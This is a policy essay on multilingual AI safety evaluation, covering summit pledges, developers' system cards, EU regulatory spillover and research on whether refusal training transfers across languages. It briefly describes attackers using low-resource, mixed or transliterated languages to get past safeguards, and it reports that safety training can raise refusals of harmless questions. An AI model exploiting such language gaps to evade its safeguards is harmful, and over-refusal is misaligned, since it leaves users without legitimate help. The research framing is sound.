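The Asia Group names eleven signatories, seven from outside India (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four from India (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage, so the list may be missing a company. The list omits xAI, whose chatbot Grok caused the image scandal a month earlier, and the French developer Mistral. It also omits Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the promise does not cover the Chinese open-weight models that a clinic in Mombasa might download.

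### Safety or usefulness?

Descriptions of the second commitment differ on whether it is about safety. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, discusses it under a heading about safety commitments, but says it is meant to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*, presents it as a way to spread access to AI and improve its performance. In a paper about weapons and cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, cites the same commitments as recognition of a gap in testing.

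The wording fits tests of usefulness better than tests of safety. A company could keep the promise by testing its model on a school exam in Kiswahili, or by studying whether farmers like its answers about maize. Neither would show whether the model refuses to write a scam message in Kiswahili, or how easily a jailbreak gets past its safeguards.

This matters less than it might seem for the parent in Mombasa, because whether a model mentions malaria is a question of accuracy as much as of safety. A good contextual test of health advice would catch the omission, while a conventional safety test that counts refusals would miss it. A promise to make models useful in Kiswahili could therefore do more for this parent than a promise to make them safe, if the companies choose to test health advice.

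The emphasis also reflects what many governments wanted. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces how the summits' focus moved from the extreme risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's spread and contribution to development at New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* connects this shift to a fear in much of the world of being left out of AI or left with systems that do not fit local needs. A health minister in a country with few doctors could reasonably worry more about a chatbot that is useless in the local language than about one that is too easy to jailbreak.

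### What the companies have done so far

Most of the relevant work that signatories have announced is in India. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced evaluations with three Indian organisations: Karya, which pays people to produce data in Indian languages; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which builds tools for courts. Sarvam AI released two models that cover 22 Indian languages, and Cohere's research arm released open-weight models for more than 70 languages, according to The Asia Group. A model can support a language without having been tested for safety in it.

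Microsoft's Samiksha is closer to what the promise describes. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built this set of evaluations with India's community health workers, according to Bhatia and colleagues. These workers know what people ask about their health and where they struggle to get information. They could tell the developers which terms people use and how long an answer they want. A similar project with community health workers in Mombasa would be a good way to find out whether a model handles fevers properly.

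OpenAI had already released IndQA in November 2025, before the summit. It is a set of 2,278 questions, written by Indian experts in 12 languages, about Indian culture and everyday life. It tests a model's knowledge of subjects such as food, law and literature, so a high score would be little evidence that the model's safeguards work.

It is hard to credit the New Delhi promise with much of this, because the companies already had commercial reasons to improve their models in Indian languages. India is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence of the promise's effect would be new tests in languages with little commercial value, such as Hausa or Somali, from companies that had not run them before February 2026.

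Progress reports may provide some of that evidence. The Asia Group expects companies to report through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, organisations can submit reports at any time and the OECD publishes them. Its next review will draw on the reports it received by 1 September 2026. A Kenyan official could therefore read what OpenAI or Google chose to report, but could not require either company to add a figure for Kiswahili.

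### The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

Two years earlier, the companies had made more specific promises about a different set of harms. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which required each company to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories after later additions.

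| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, later 20 | At least 11 |
| Subject | Severe risks from the most advanced models | How people use AI, and how to evaluate it across languages and cultures |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, for safety frameworks | The next summit for usage data, none for language evaluations |
| What the public can see | Each company's framework | Usage data and, probably, voluntary progress reports |
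| Languages | Not mentioned | "Under-represented" languages, without a list |

Only seven of the 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments appear on The Asia Group's list of signatories for New Delhi. Companies such as Mistral, xAI and China's Zhipu promised in Seoul to manage severe risks but did not join the New Delhi promise on languages.

The Seoul promise is fairly good evidence that a voluntary deadline can work. In March 2025, weeks after the Paris summit, the research group METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies. Several signatories still had none, but anyone could check which companies had published one. The second New Delhi commitment is harder to check in this way because it does not ask for a particular document by a particular date.

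The Seoul text also gives an unrepresented market less influence than a company's home market. Each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with input from trusted actors including, where appropriate, its home government, which for OpenAI is the United States. A company may also consult Kenya, but the text does not suggest doing so.

Among the resulting frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are especially influential. The thresholds in their 2025 versions depend on what a model can do and how much damage could follow, with no reference to the user's language or region. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, and, as under SB 53, those people could be anywhere.

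Capability thresholds give a company little reason to test a model's abilities in Kiswahili. A model crosses OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. If it can do so in English, it has crossed the threshold, whatever it can do in other languages.

Languages matter much more once a model has crossed such a threshold, because the company's safeguards then have to hold in whichever language an attacker picks. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that they had accounted for this by translating some of the training examples for their filters, which block help with weapons, into other languages. Leaving models poorly guarded has since become more dangerous. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released.

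In 2025, the three frameworks mainly covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development or escapes control. Google DeepMind's also covered large-scale manipulation. Wrong advice about malaria could kill thousands of children without falling into any of these categories. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the state can't use that requirement to enforce anything on a subject a framework leaves out.

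Companies keep making new pledges, and it is unclear what happens to the old ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the future of the Seoul standards an open question now that the summits have moved on to other subjects. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, which list ten principles for responsible development. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces them to a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, which focuses on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

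### What developers publish about their tests

Developers usually release a new model with a *system card* or *model card* describing how they tested it and what they found. The cards show that some companies test safety in more languages than their frameworks require, but the companies use different questions and report the results differently. The table compares documents for five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's open-weight Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All four companies have since released newer models.

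| Model and date of document | Languages | Subject of the tests | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba | School science and common misconceptions | Scores by language, below English but much better than those of older models |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | English only | Harmful content | A general improvement on earlier Gemma models |
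| DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 | 50 | Harmful requests | About 74% safe answers from the model alone and 86% with a filter |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Several, not named | Harmful content | One figure for the change since the previous model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Several, including Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin and Russian | Harmful requests | Very high rates of harmless answers in each language |

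Gemma 3 has the clearest gap between a product and its tests. Google advertised support for more than 140 languages but acknowledged in the model card that its safety tests used only English prompts. A developer in Nairobi who chose Gemma for its Kiswahili therefore got no evidence from the card that its safeguards worked in that language. Google deserves some credit for stating the limitation, since reporting only a good safety score would have been more misleading.

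DeepSeek covered by far the most languages, but it relied on a machine judge, which can miss more failures in some languages than in others. Its result is also less reassuring for people who download the model, because about 12 percentage points of the safety score came from a filter in DeepSeek's own service. A clinic in Mombasa that runs the weights on its own computer would get the unfiltered model, which scored 74%, unless it added a filter itself.

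GPT-4o's system card shows that a large company can test African languages when it wants to. On the science questions, the score gap between English and Hausa fell from about 54 percentage points with an older OpenAI model to under 20 with GPT-4o. Like IndQA, though, these questions tested knowledge, not safeguards.

A good score in the tested languages is also weak evidence about the others. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to the alignment section of its card for a much newer model, cautioning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). This caution was about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally well to untested languages.

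EU law has made companies disclose a little about the languages in their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial amounts of text in the EU's official languages and others. A Kenyan reader can learn almost nothing about Kiswahili from that description. Even a detailed breakdown would show only what the model learned from, which is a poor guide to how well its safeguards work.

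### What the industry's own experts recommend

The best advice on covering more languages comes from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In its July 2026 brief on multilingual evaluations for weapons and cyber risks, the Forum accepts that no programme can cover all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in full depth, and suggests dividing them into three tiers.

1. High-priority languages would get the most complete evaluations. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
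2. A further set of languages would get basic evaluations.
3. Low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety testing and some targeted research.

The brief does not assign any language to a tier. Kiswahili, with tens of millions of speakers, could plausibly belong in the first or second. Giriama would almost certainly be in the third, and its speakers' protection would depend on where developers set the minimum. The brief does not specify a number of prompts or an acceptable failure rate.

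The Forum makes an exception for jailbreaks, recommending tests in more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can use any language. Attackers can also mix two languages in one prompt, or write one language in another's script. A developer that tested only prompts entirely in English or entirely in Hindi script might miss a request in Hindi spelled with Latin letters, which is how many Indians type it.

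The brief also asks developers to report results separately by language, type of harm and method of attack, and to show how often human graders disagreed. An overall score can hide a serious failure. Suppose a developer tests its model with the same number of harmful prompts in each of ten languages. If the model fails on 1% of prompts in nine languages and 20% in the tenth, the average failure rate is only 2.9%.

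Another recommendation is to test the model and the finished product separately, since a failure in Kiswahili could come from the weights or from a filter. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used in Anthropic's own chatbot than without any such instructions. A start-up in Nairobi that builds a health chatbot on Claude has to write its own instructions, so results from Anthropic's chatbot would overstate how safe the start-up's product is.

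For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum wants tests to measure *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Uplift depends on language, because a model that answers fluently in a language where web searches find little useful material on a pathogen may add more than it would in English. Translation tools reduce the difference, since an attacker can search in English and translate the results. The same advice can also be more dangerous in countries where biological materials are easier to buy.

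These tests are hard to staff. Someone who grades an answer about nerve agents in Telugu needs to know both Telugu and chemistry. Export controls may also limit who can see the questions, and every translator who sees them could leak them. Tests of advice about fevers don't have these problems. Kenya has many clinicians who speak Kiswahili, and a leaked question about malaria endangers nobody, although the developer would have to replace it if it ended up in training data.

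But the brief does not cover advice about fevers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported organisation, focuses mainly on significant risks to public safety and security, including these weapons and advanced cyber threats, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). If companies followed the brief perfectly, they might have better evidence about whether a model refuses to help a terrorist in Giriama than about whether it gives a parent sound medical advice in Kiswahili. Most of the brief's methods would transfer easily to health advice, especially having native speakers write the questions and reporting results by language, and companies could apply them without waiting for further guidance.

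### Box-ticking and the 7,000 languages

Bhatia and colleagues worry that the New Delhi promise could become a "box-checking exercise". A company could fulfil its promise to strengthen multilingual evaluations by funding a small Hindi dataset, translating an English health test into Hindi, running it once and mentioning the project in its next report. People in India would still not know whether the model had improved, and the work would not have helped anyone in Kenya.

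Gaps in existing tests make this outcome more likely. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research review that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and many evaluations are not specific to a field such as health. A company that used whatever test already existed in a language could truthfully report that it had tested the language, but learn little about how its model performs in the uses that matter.

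Other critics object to relying on promises at all. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International argued after the summit that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable rules that prevent abuses and give victims a remedy. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control were urgent topics in the corridors but missing from the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, called it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

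The companies' best reply is that nobody could test a model properly in 7,000 languages, and they are right. The 2025 joint exercise by the safety institutes used about 700 prompts. Running that many in each of 7,000 languages would produce 4.9 million answers per model. If a native speaker took two minutes to grade each one, the grading would take about 163,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working full time for a year. Many of the languages have too few speakers online for testers to find any graders.

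This is an argument against testing every language, but the critics mostly ask for much less. With 50 languages, the same calculation gives 35,000 answers and about 1,170 hours of grading, or three working days for one grader in each language. Writing good local questions would take longer than grading, and a careful test would need several graders and repeated runs, but this is still a small job for a company with a billion users. According to Ethnologue, the standard catalogue of the world's languages, 23 languages account for more than half of the world's people. DeepSeek's test in 50 languages suggests that the number of languages is not the main obstacle, at least when a machine does the grading.

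A company that cannot cover every language can still disclose which ones it has covered. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to document the trade-offs behind their choice and to agree on standards for disclosure. Before the Geneva summit, signatories could publish the languages they tested for each model, along with the number of prompts, the types of harm and the failure rates. This would fit the New Delhi promise as it stands, and would reveal little to attackers if companies left out the weapons questions and the languages in which safeguards against weapons requests are weakest.

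Published results would still come from each company's own tests, and a company could choose easy questions. Bhatia and colleagues therefore also call for independent evaluators and for protection from legal threats for researchers who test models in good faith. They point out that companies choose which researchers get access under current schemes, which is a basic weakness.

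## Do rules in one market make models safer in others?

A safety rule for one market often makes a model safer in others, because companies usually offer the same weights everywhere. However, the improvement is limited to what the rule covers, and it is often smaller in languages that the company did not use for training or testing. If the EU pushed OpenAI to make ChatGPT more reliable at refusing to write scam messages, people in Mombasa would probably benefit too. But the EU has no rule on testing advice about children's fevers, so they can't benefit in the same way there.

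### Bradford's five conditions

The *Brussels Effect* is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it in 2012 and published a book about it in 2020. The effect is *de facto* when companies follow EU rules outside the EU without being legally required to, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws. Data protection is the standard example of both. Many websites ask visitors everywhere to accept cookies because EU law requires them to ask Europeans, according to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) cites California and Brazil as places whose privacy laws drew on the EU's.

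According to Bradford, the de facto effect needs a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, targets that cannot easily escape them, and a product that companies cannot cheaply split into one version for that market and another for the rest. AI models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

The EU is a large market, with about 450 million people. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) separates the market's absolute size, which determines whether a company stays in the EU, from its size relative to other markets, which affects whether the company sells the EU version elsewhere. Judging by Microsoft's usage data, only about a tenth of the world's AI users live in the EU. That is enough to make most companies stay, but a company would hesitate to adopt a rule worldwide if it annoyed the other nine tenths.

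A capable regulator can write workable rules and punish companies that break them. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, thought the EU could do both, partly because it has decades of experience with product safety law. The 2026 decision to postpone the high-risk requirements, which lawmakers blamed on late standards and slow national authorities, suggests that Almada and Radu were too optimistic.

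The rules also have to be stricter than other countries' on at least some points, or companies would have nothing to change. Almada and Radu considered the AI Act strict on the most capable general-purpose models and on high-risk systems, but much less demanding on ordinary AI products.

The fourth condition, which Bradford calls *inelasticity*, mostly holds. A bank can move its money to a country with looser rules, but people in Lyon will not move abroad to use a different chatbot. Providers can still avoid the Act's high-risk requirements because, as Almada and Radu note, they can declare their own systems not to be high-risk without an outside assessment.

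The fifth condition, *non-divisibility*, varies from one part of an AI product to another, and it largely decides who benefits from a European rule.

### What researchers predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, before ChatGPT was released. They thought companies were likely to follow parts of it outside the EU without being required to, especially the requirements for medical devices and for some software that manages workers. They also thought that the general-purpose models underneath many products might change worldwide if compliance required companies to train them differently. They expected little effect abroad from the Act's bans, or in markets that already differ by country, such as credit scoring.

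They described four ways the law itself could spread. A government might copy it because it expects EU law to be well made, or because the EU promotes it in international bodies. Companies that already follow the EU's rules might lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. The EU can also use trade conditions to pressure other countries.

Brookings expected the Act to have less effect outside the EU. It gave LinkedIn as an example of a product that would change everywhere, because data from users in different countries feed the same algorithms. But a developer that builds separate hiring tools for each country or language could follow the Act only in the EU, and might test the other tools less carefully, since nobody would check. This matters for language coverage because a company can easily run a safety test in German and skip the one in Kiswahili.

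Almada and Radu worried that if the Act did spread, its flaws could spread with it. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so lawmakers based the Act mainly on their power over the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which treats risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. That works well for a lift, but it can miss violations of rights that are hard to express as numbers, and harms that are small individually but add up. Slightly worse health advice across millions of conversations in Kiswahili could arguably add up in this way. Other governments do not share the EU's legal constraint and could write a better law, but those with few technical experts might copy the Act as it is.

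Crum doubts that any one jurisdiction will set the standard. Privacy was a familiar problem when the EU wrote its data protection law, but regulators are still unsure what AI's main risks are, and the Act leaves much open. He expects something closer to *experimentalist governance*, in which jurisdictions try different rules, watch one another and borrow what works. The safety institutes' joint exercise of 2025 fits this description well. The EU was one of several participants, and the tests included Kiswahili and Telugu, which EU law does not require anyone to test.

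### What has happened so far

Parts of the EU's approach are spreading, but few countries have copied the Act's full set of obligations. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA found in 2025 that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, although Peru had passed two laws that echoed the EU's. Canada's bill had already died that January, when the parliamentary session ended, and Brazil's has yet to become law. Norway is adopting the Act itself because of its close ties to the EU's single market. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk and transparency but not its demanding checks before a product goes on sale. Vietnam's later law also sorts systems by risk.

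A faithful copy of the Act could help people in an unrepresented market more than the original does. If Kenya passed the Act's rule on representative data with "Kenya" in place of "the Union", a developer selling a hiring tool in Nairobi would have to use data that represented Kenyan applicants. Kenya would also have to enforce the rule. Enforcement is in doubt in Peru, where CEPA reports that analysts question the country's capacity to enforce its own laws.

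The de facto effect is harder to assess. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. This is weak evidence of a Brussels Effect, because an American company that sells in the EU has to comply there anyway, and it could mention the Act without following it in Kenya.

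Siegmann and Anderljung's main prediction also remains untested. It concerned high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and the requirements for those tools will not apply until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but companies were already testing whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks before then, so it is difficult to tell which later tests they ran because of the Act.

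There is better evidence that companies can treat the EU separately when they want to. Apple kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules. Meta released its Llama 4 models the following month but did not license them to people who live in the EU or companies based there, although they may use products that others build on the models. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision. In response to the Grok scandal, xAI made one change for all users and limited another to places where the images were illegal.

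Llama 4 shows a weakness in the argument from market size. A company with paying subscribers in the EU loses revenue if it leaves, but one that gives its weights away loses much less by barring Europeans from downloading them. A clinic in Mombasa can still download the model. If developers of open-weight models respond to strict rules by avoiding the EU, those rules will not make the clinic's model any safer.

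### Which safety measures cross borders

Siegmann and Anderljung compare making two versions of a product to a fork in the production process. An early fork means building much of the product twice, while a late one can be as simple as switching off a feature. Tesla, their example of a late fork, used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

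An AI model begins with *pre-training*, the long and expensive stage in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Safety training comes later and costs much less, and filters and product settings are added after that. The table shows what a company would have to do at each layer to limit a safety improvement to the EU.

| Layer | How to limit an improvement to the EU | Who else benefits if the company doesn't limit it |
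|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Train a second model from scratch | Users everywhere |
| Safety training | Maintain a second set of weights | Users everywhere, but less in some languages |
| Filters | Switch them off in other countries | People who write in the languages the filters cover |
| Product settings | Check the user's location | Users everywhere, if the settings suit them |
| Human review | Hire reviewers only for EU cases | People whose languages the reviewers read |

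Suppose that maintaining a separate EU version costs *D* a year and extending the improvement to the rest of the world costs *G*. Leaving aside its reputation, a company will extend the improvement if

*D* > *G*.

The clearest case is removing instructions for making nerve agents from the pre-training text. A second pre-training run could be very expensive, and hardly any honest customers would miss the instructions, so *D* is far larger than *G*.

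For safety training, *D* is smaller than it may seem. A company could save a copy of the model before the extra training and serve that copy outside the EU. It would then have to test, update and secure two models, which is inconvenient but feasible. *G* depends on what the training does. If it stops the model from helping with cyberattacks, the company has little reason to keep the old version anywhere. If it makes the model refuse many harmless questions, users outside the EU might leave for a competitor, and the company might decide that a second version is worth maintaining.

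Human review is the opposite case, because *G* grows with the number of users. If a European rule led a company to hire 100 people to review conversations about self-harm, and its users were spread across countries like AI users in general, it would need about 900 more to cover the rest of the world. Limiting the review to EU users costs almost nothing, because the company can usually tell from an internet address where a user is.

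A filter can fail to protect some users even if nobody decided to exclude them. If a company trains a filter only on the EU's 24 official languages and uses it worldwide, the filter may miss a harmful request in Wolof because it processes Wolof poorly.

People who adapt an open-weight model can also weaken its safeguards by accident. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, one of which found that further training on a new language can weaken a model's safeguards even when all the training text is harmless. A start-up in Nairobi that trains a model on more Kiswahili to improve its health advice could therefore undo some of the developer's safety training without realising it.

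### French and Wolof in Dakar

Suppose that OpenAI, under pressure from the Commission, retrains ChatGPT to give better answers in French about fevers in small children. A mother in Dakar, Senegal, who writes in French uses the same model in the same language as a parent in Lyon, so nearly all of the improvement should reach her. But the answers may not suit Senegal. For the parent in Lyon, a good answer might include a question about whether the child has recently travelled to a country with malaria. The mother in Dakar could truthfully answer no, because her child has never left Senegal, where malaria is common. The model might then rule out malaria when it should still be considering it.

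A user in Dakar who writes in Wolof gets the same weights as one who writes in French, but the safety improvement has to carry over between languages as well as countries. How much carries over depends on how the model has learned Wolof and how closely it connects Wolof sentences to their French equivalents. French is the main language of schooling in Senegal, so people who write it comfortably tend to be better educated. A European rule could therefore help better-off people in Dakar more than their neighbours, even though both groups use the same model.

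The following example uses invented numbers. A regulator requires a company to reduce unsafe answers in English, and the company cuts its English failure rate from 20% to 5%, a gain of 15 percentage points. In another language, which the rule does not cover, the failure rate was 30%. If 60% of the gain carries over, that rate falls by 9 points, to 21%.

Speakers of both languages are safer, and every 1,000 risky prompts in the other language now produce 90 fewer unsafe answers. But the safety gap between the languages has grown from 10 points to 16, and answers in the other language are still slightly less safe than English answers were before the rule.

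More generally, if the gain in the regulated language is *g* and a share *t* of it carries over, then

new gap = old gap + (1 − *t*)*g*.

A language that started out less safe therefore falls further behind whenever *t* is below 1, even though its speakers gain. A parent should still welcome the rule, because the failure rate in her own language matters more to her than the gap between languages. The gap matters more to someone asking whether companies protect speakers of different languages equally.

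### How much safety training carries over

Researchers have measured something close to *t* in several models. The table shows failure rates on harmful requests before and after safety training, first in the languages that received the training or the most attention, and then in others. The last column divides the fall in the failure rate in the other languages by the fall in the main ones, as in the invented example.

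| Study and model | Main languages | Other languages | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | High-resource: 77.4% to 35.6% | Low-resource: 80.4% to 57.0% | 56% |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 8B | English: 74.7% to 0.9% | Six lower-resource EU languages: 59.0% to 3.3% | 76% |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 70B | English: 81.1% to 0.05% | Six lower-resource EU languages: 68.7% to 9.1% | 74% |
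| Neuwinger and colleagues, Apertus 8B | 43 languages: 10.2% to 1.1% | 16 languages: 11.0% to 2.3% | 96% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 43 languages: 16.0% to 2.0% | 16 languages: 16.0% to 2.1% | 99% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 43 languages: 24.3% to 2.8% | 16 languages: 15.1% to 3.3% | 55% |

The oldest result most resembles the invented example. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared the basic version of Llama 2 with the version Meta had trained to be a safe chatbot. Failures fell in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but the gap between them grew from 3 points to about 21. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered, so some of the improvement in low-resource languages may have come from training in them.

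The comparison also leaves out irrelevant answers. The chatbot gave a relevant answer to only 37% of prompts in low-resource languages, against 91% in high-resource ones. When irrelevant answers are included, harmful ones made up roughly 20% of all answers in low-resource languages before the training and 21% after. The training made the chatbot better at both refusing and understanding requests, and in these languages the two effects on the share of harmful answers roughly cancelled out.

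Shen and colleagues then tried training on translated data in the low-resource languages, but it barely helped. They concluded that the model had learned too little of these languages in pre-training. Lemofouet and colleagues also name uneven pre-training as one of the main causes of the safety gap. If that is right, a rule that requires more safety training will have limited effects in languages the model hardly knows.

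In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran a cleaner test of how English safety training affects other languages. They took two Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled and trained them to refuse again using 2,889 English examples. In the larger model, failures in English almost disappeared, but failures in Slovenian only fell from 73% to 20%. Training on all 12 of the study's languages reduced the average failure rate in the lower-resource languages to 0.8%.

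They conclude that training only in English is not enough. Their results support this for the larger model, although the 12-language training also used 12 times as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The smaller model failed less often in the lower-resource languages after English-only training (3.3%) than after training in all 12 languages (6.0%). Both models had also gone through ordinary safety training before their refusals were disabled, so the English examples may have partly restored refusals they had already learned in Slovenian. If so, the table overstates how much a new safeguard would carry over to other languages.

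The most encouraging results come from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which trained three small open models on safety examples in 44 languages, including English, and tested them in 16 others. Failure rates in the untrained languages fell almost to the level of the trained ones. Olmo's failure rate fell by 21.5 points in the trained languages and only 55% as much in the untrained ones. That comparison understates the benefit, because its failure rate in the untrained languages was only 15.1% to begin with. Training removed 78% of its failures there, compared with 88% in the trained languages.

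However, many of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian, and Galician to Portuguese. Only two, Hausa and Zulu, are from sub-Saharan Africa, and one model, Apertus, improved least in these. Its failure rate fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu. In Yoruba and Amharic, which were in the training set, its failure rates fell from 26.7% and 31.8% to less than 1.5%. So training in an African language can work very well, at least in this model, and training in other languages is not always a good substitute.

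A rule that led companies to train models in the EU's official languages would probably help speakers of Bosnian a great deal. There is too little evidence to say whether it would help speakers of Wolof. Wolof was not among the 60 languages Neuwinger and colleagues tested, and *LSR* describes West African languages as particularly absent from safety research.

How well safety training carries over to other languages depends on the model as well as the language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after training only in high-resource languages, Gemma 2 9B failed on 1.2% of the harmful prompts in one multilingual set, and Qwen3 8B failed on 5.9%. Qwen3 failed on 23.4% of a second set. A regulator therefore could not use one value of *t* for every company.

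*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of small models instead of grading their answers. It measures how that activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts in English, and how much of the difference also appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, less than 10% did. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%.

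This suggests that English safety training barely reaches these languages, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a model fails. Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English signal in Llama for Hausa. Yet Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, before they gave it extra training, failed less often in Hausa (8.7%) than in Swahili (16.8%). The studies used different prompts, and the model may have understood Hausa less well than Swahili. I would put more weight on the graded answers, since those are what users see.

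All these studies measure either whether models refuse harmful requests or how models represent those requests. None shows how much a model's medical advice in Kiswahili improves when a company improves it in French. Facts may carry over more easily than refusals, since a model that gives the right dose of paracetamol in French may well give it in Kiswahili. But a fact such as the need for a quick malaria test in Mombasa can't carry over if the company never added it when improving the model for Lyon.

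### When English results mislead

A regulator that checks only English could approve a model that is much less safe in other languages. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English, but with 13.7% of the translated versions. A rule that required only a low failure rate in English would give the company no reason to make this model safer.

English results can also overstate how often a model fails in other languages. Llama 3.3 70B failed on 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones, while Qwen3.5 27B failed on 0.5% or less in either case. A company can find out whether its model's English results hold in other languages only by testing it in them. A rule could require companies to test their models in a sample of languages they had not used in safety training and publish the results. This would show how far their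 safety work carries over without requiring a full evaluation in every language.

### When spillover does harm

When extra safety spreads to other markets, so does extra caution. After Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B to refuse harmful requests, it refused 19.8% of non-English questions that were harmless but resembled harmful ones, up from 2.7%. Human reviewers thought some of these questions were not harmless, so the true increase may be smaller. But if a European rule made a model too cautious about questions on drugs and children, the model could stop answering a parent in Mombasa who asks about paracetamol, and who can less easily phone a doctor instead than a parent in Lyon can.

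Safety training can also make a model less safe in a particular language. Olmo's failure rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. One possible explanation is that the model had seemed safe because its Amharic was too poor for it to answer, and the training improved its Amharic enough that it could. A company that looked only at the average across languages would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in Amharic.

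A European approval may also reassure people too much. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the EU's CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to show that they meet EU rules, serves as a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand. A hospital in Mombasa might reasonably trust a tool that sorts patients by urgency because it carries the mark. But the provider may have tested the tool only on European patients, very few of whom had malaria. Without the mark, the hospital might have run its own trial.

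Countries that copy the Act can end up with its costs and few of its benefits. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Commission estimate that the draft Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and another study that put the figure as high as 17%. A large American company can spread much of that cost over many markets, while a start-up in Nairobi that sells only in Kenya cannot. If Kenya adopted the same rules without enough staff to check foreign companies, the only company to follow them might be the start-up, which might also be the most likely to test in Kiswahili.

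Compliance work can also divert staff from testing in other languages. Suppose a company can grade 20,000 answers by hand before each release, and spreads them evenly over 20 languages, including Kiswahili and Hindi. A new European rule then requires it to grade 800 answers in each of the EU's 24 official languages. That takes 19,200 answers, leaving 800 for all other languages combined. The company could hire more graders, and the tools it built for Maltese might make it cheaper to test in Kiswahili later. But if its managers treat the safety budget as fixed, a rule that improves testing for half a million Maltese speakers could reduce it for tens of millions of Kiswahili speakers.

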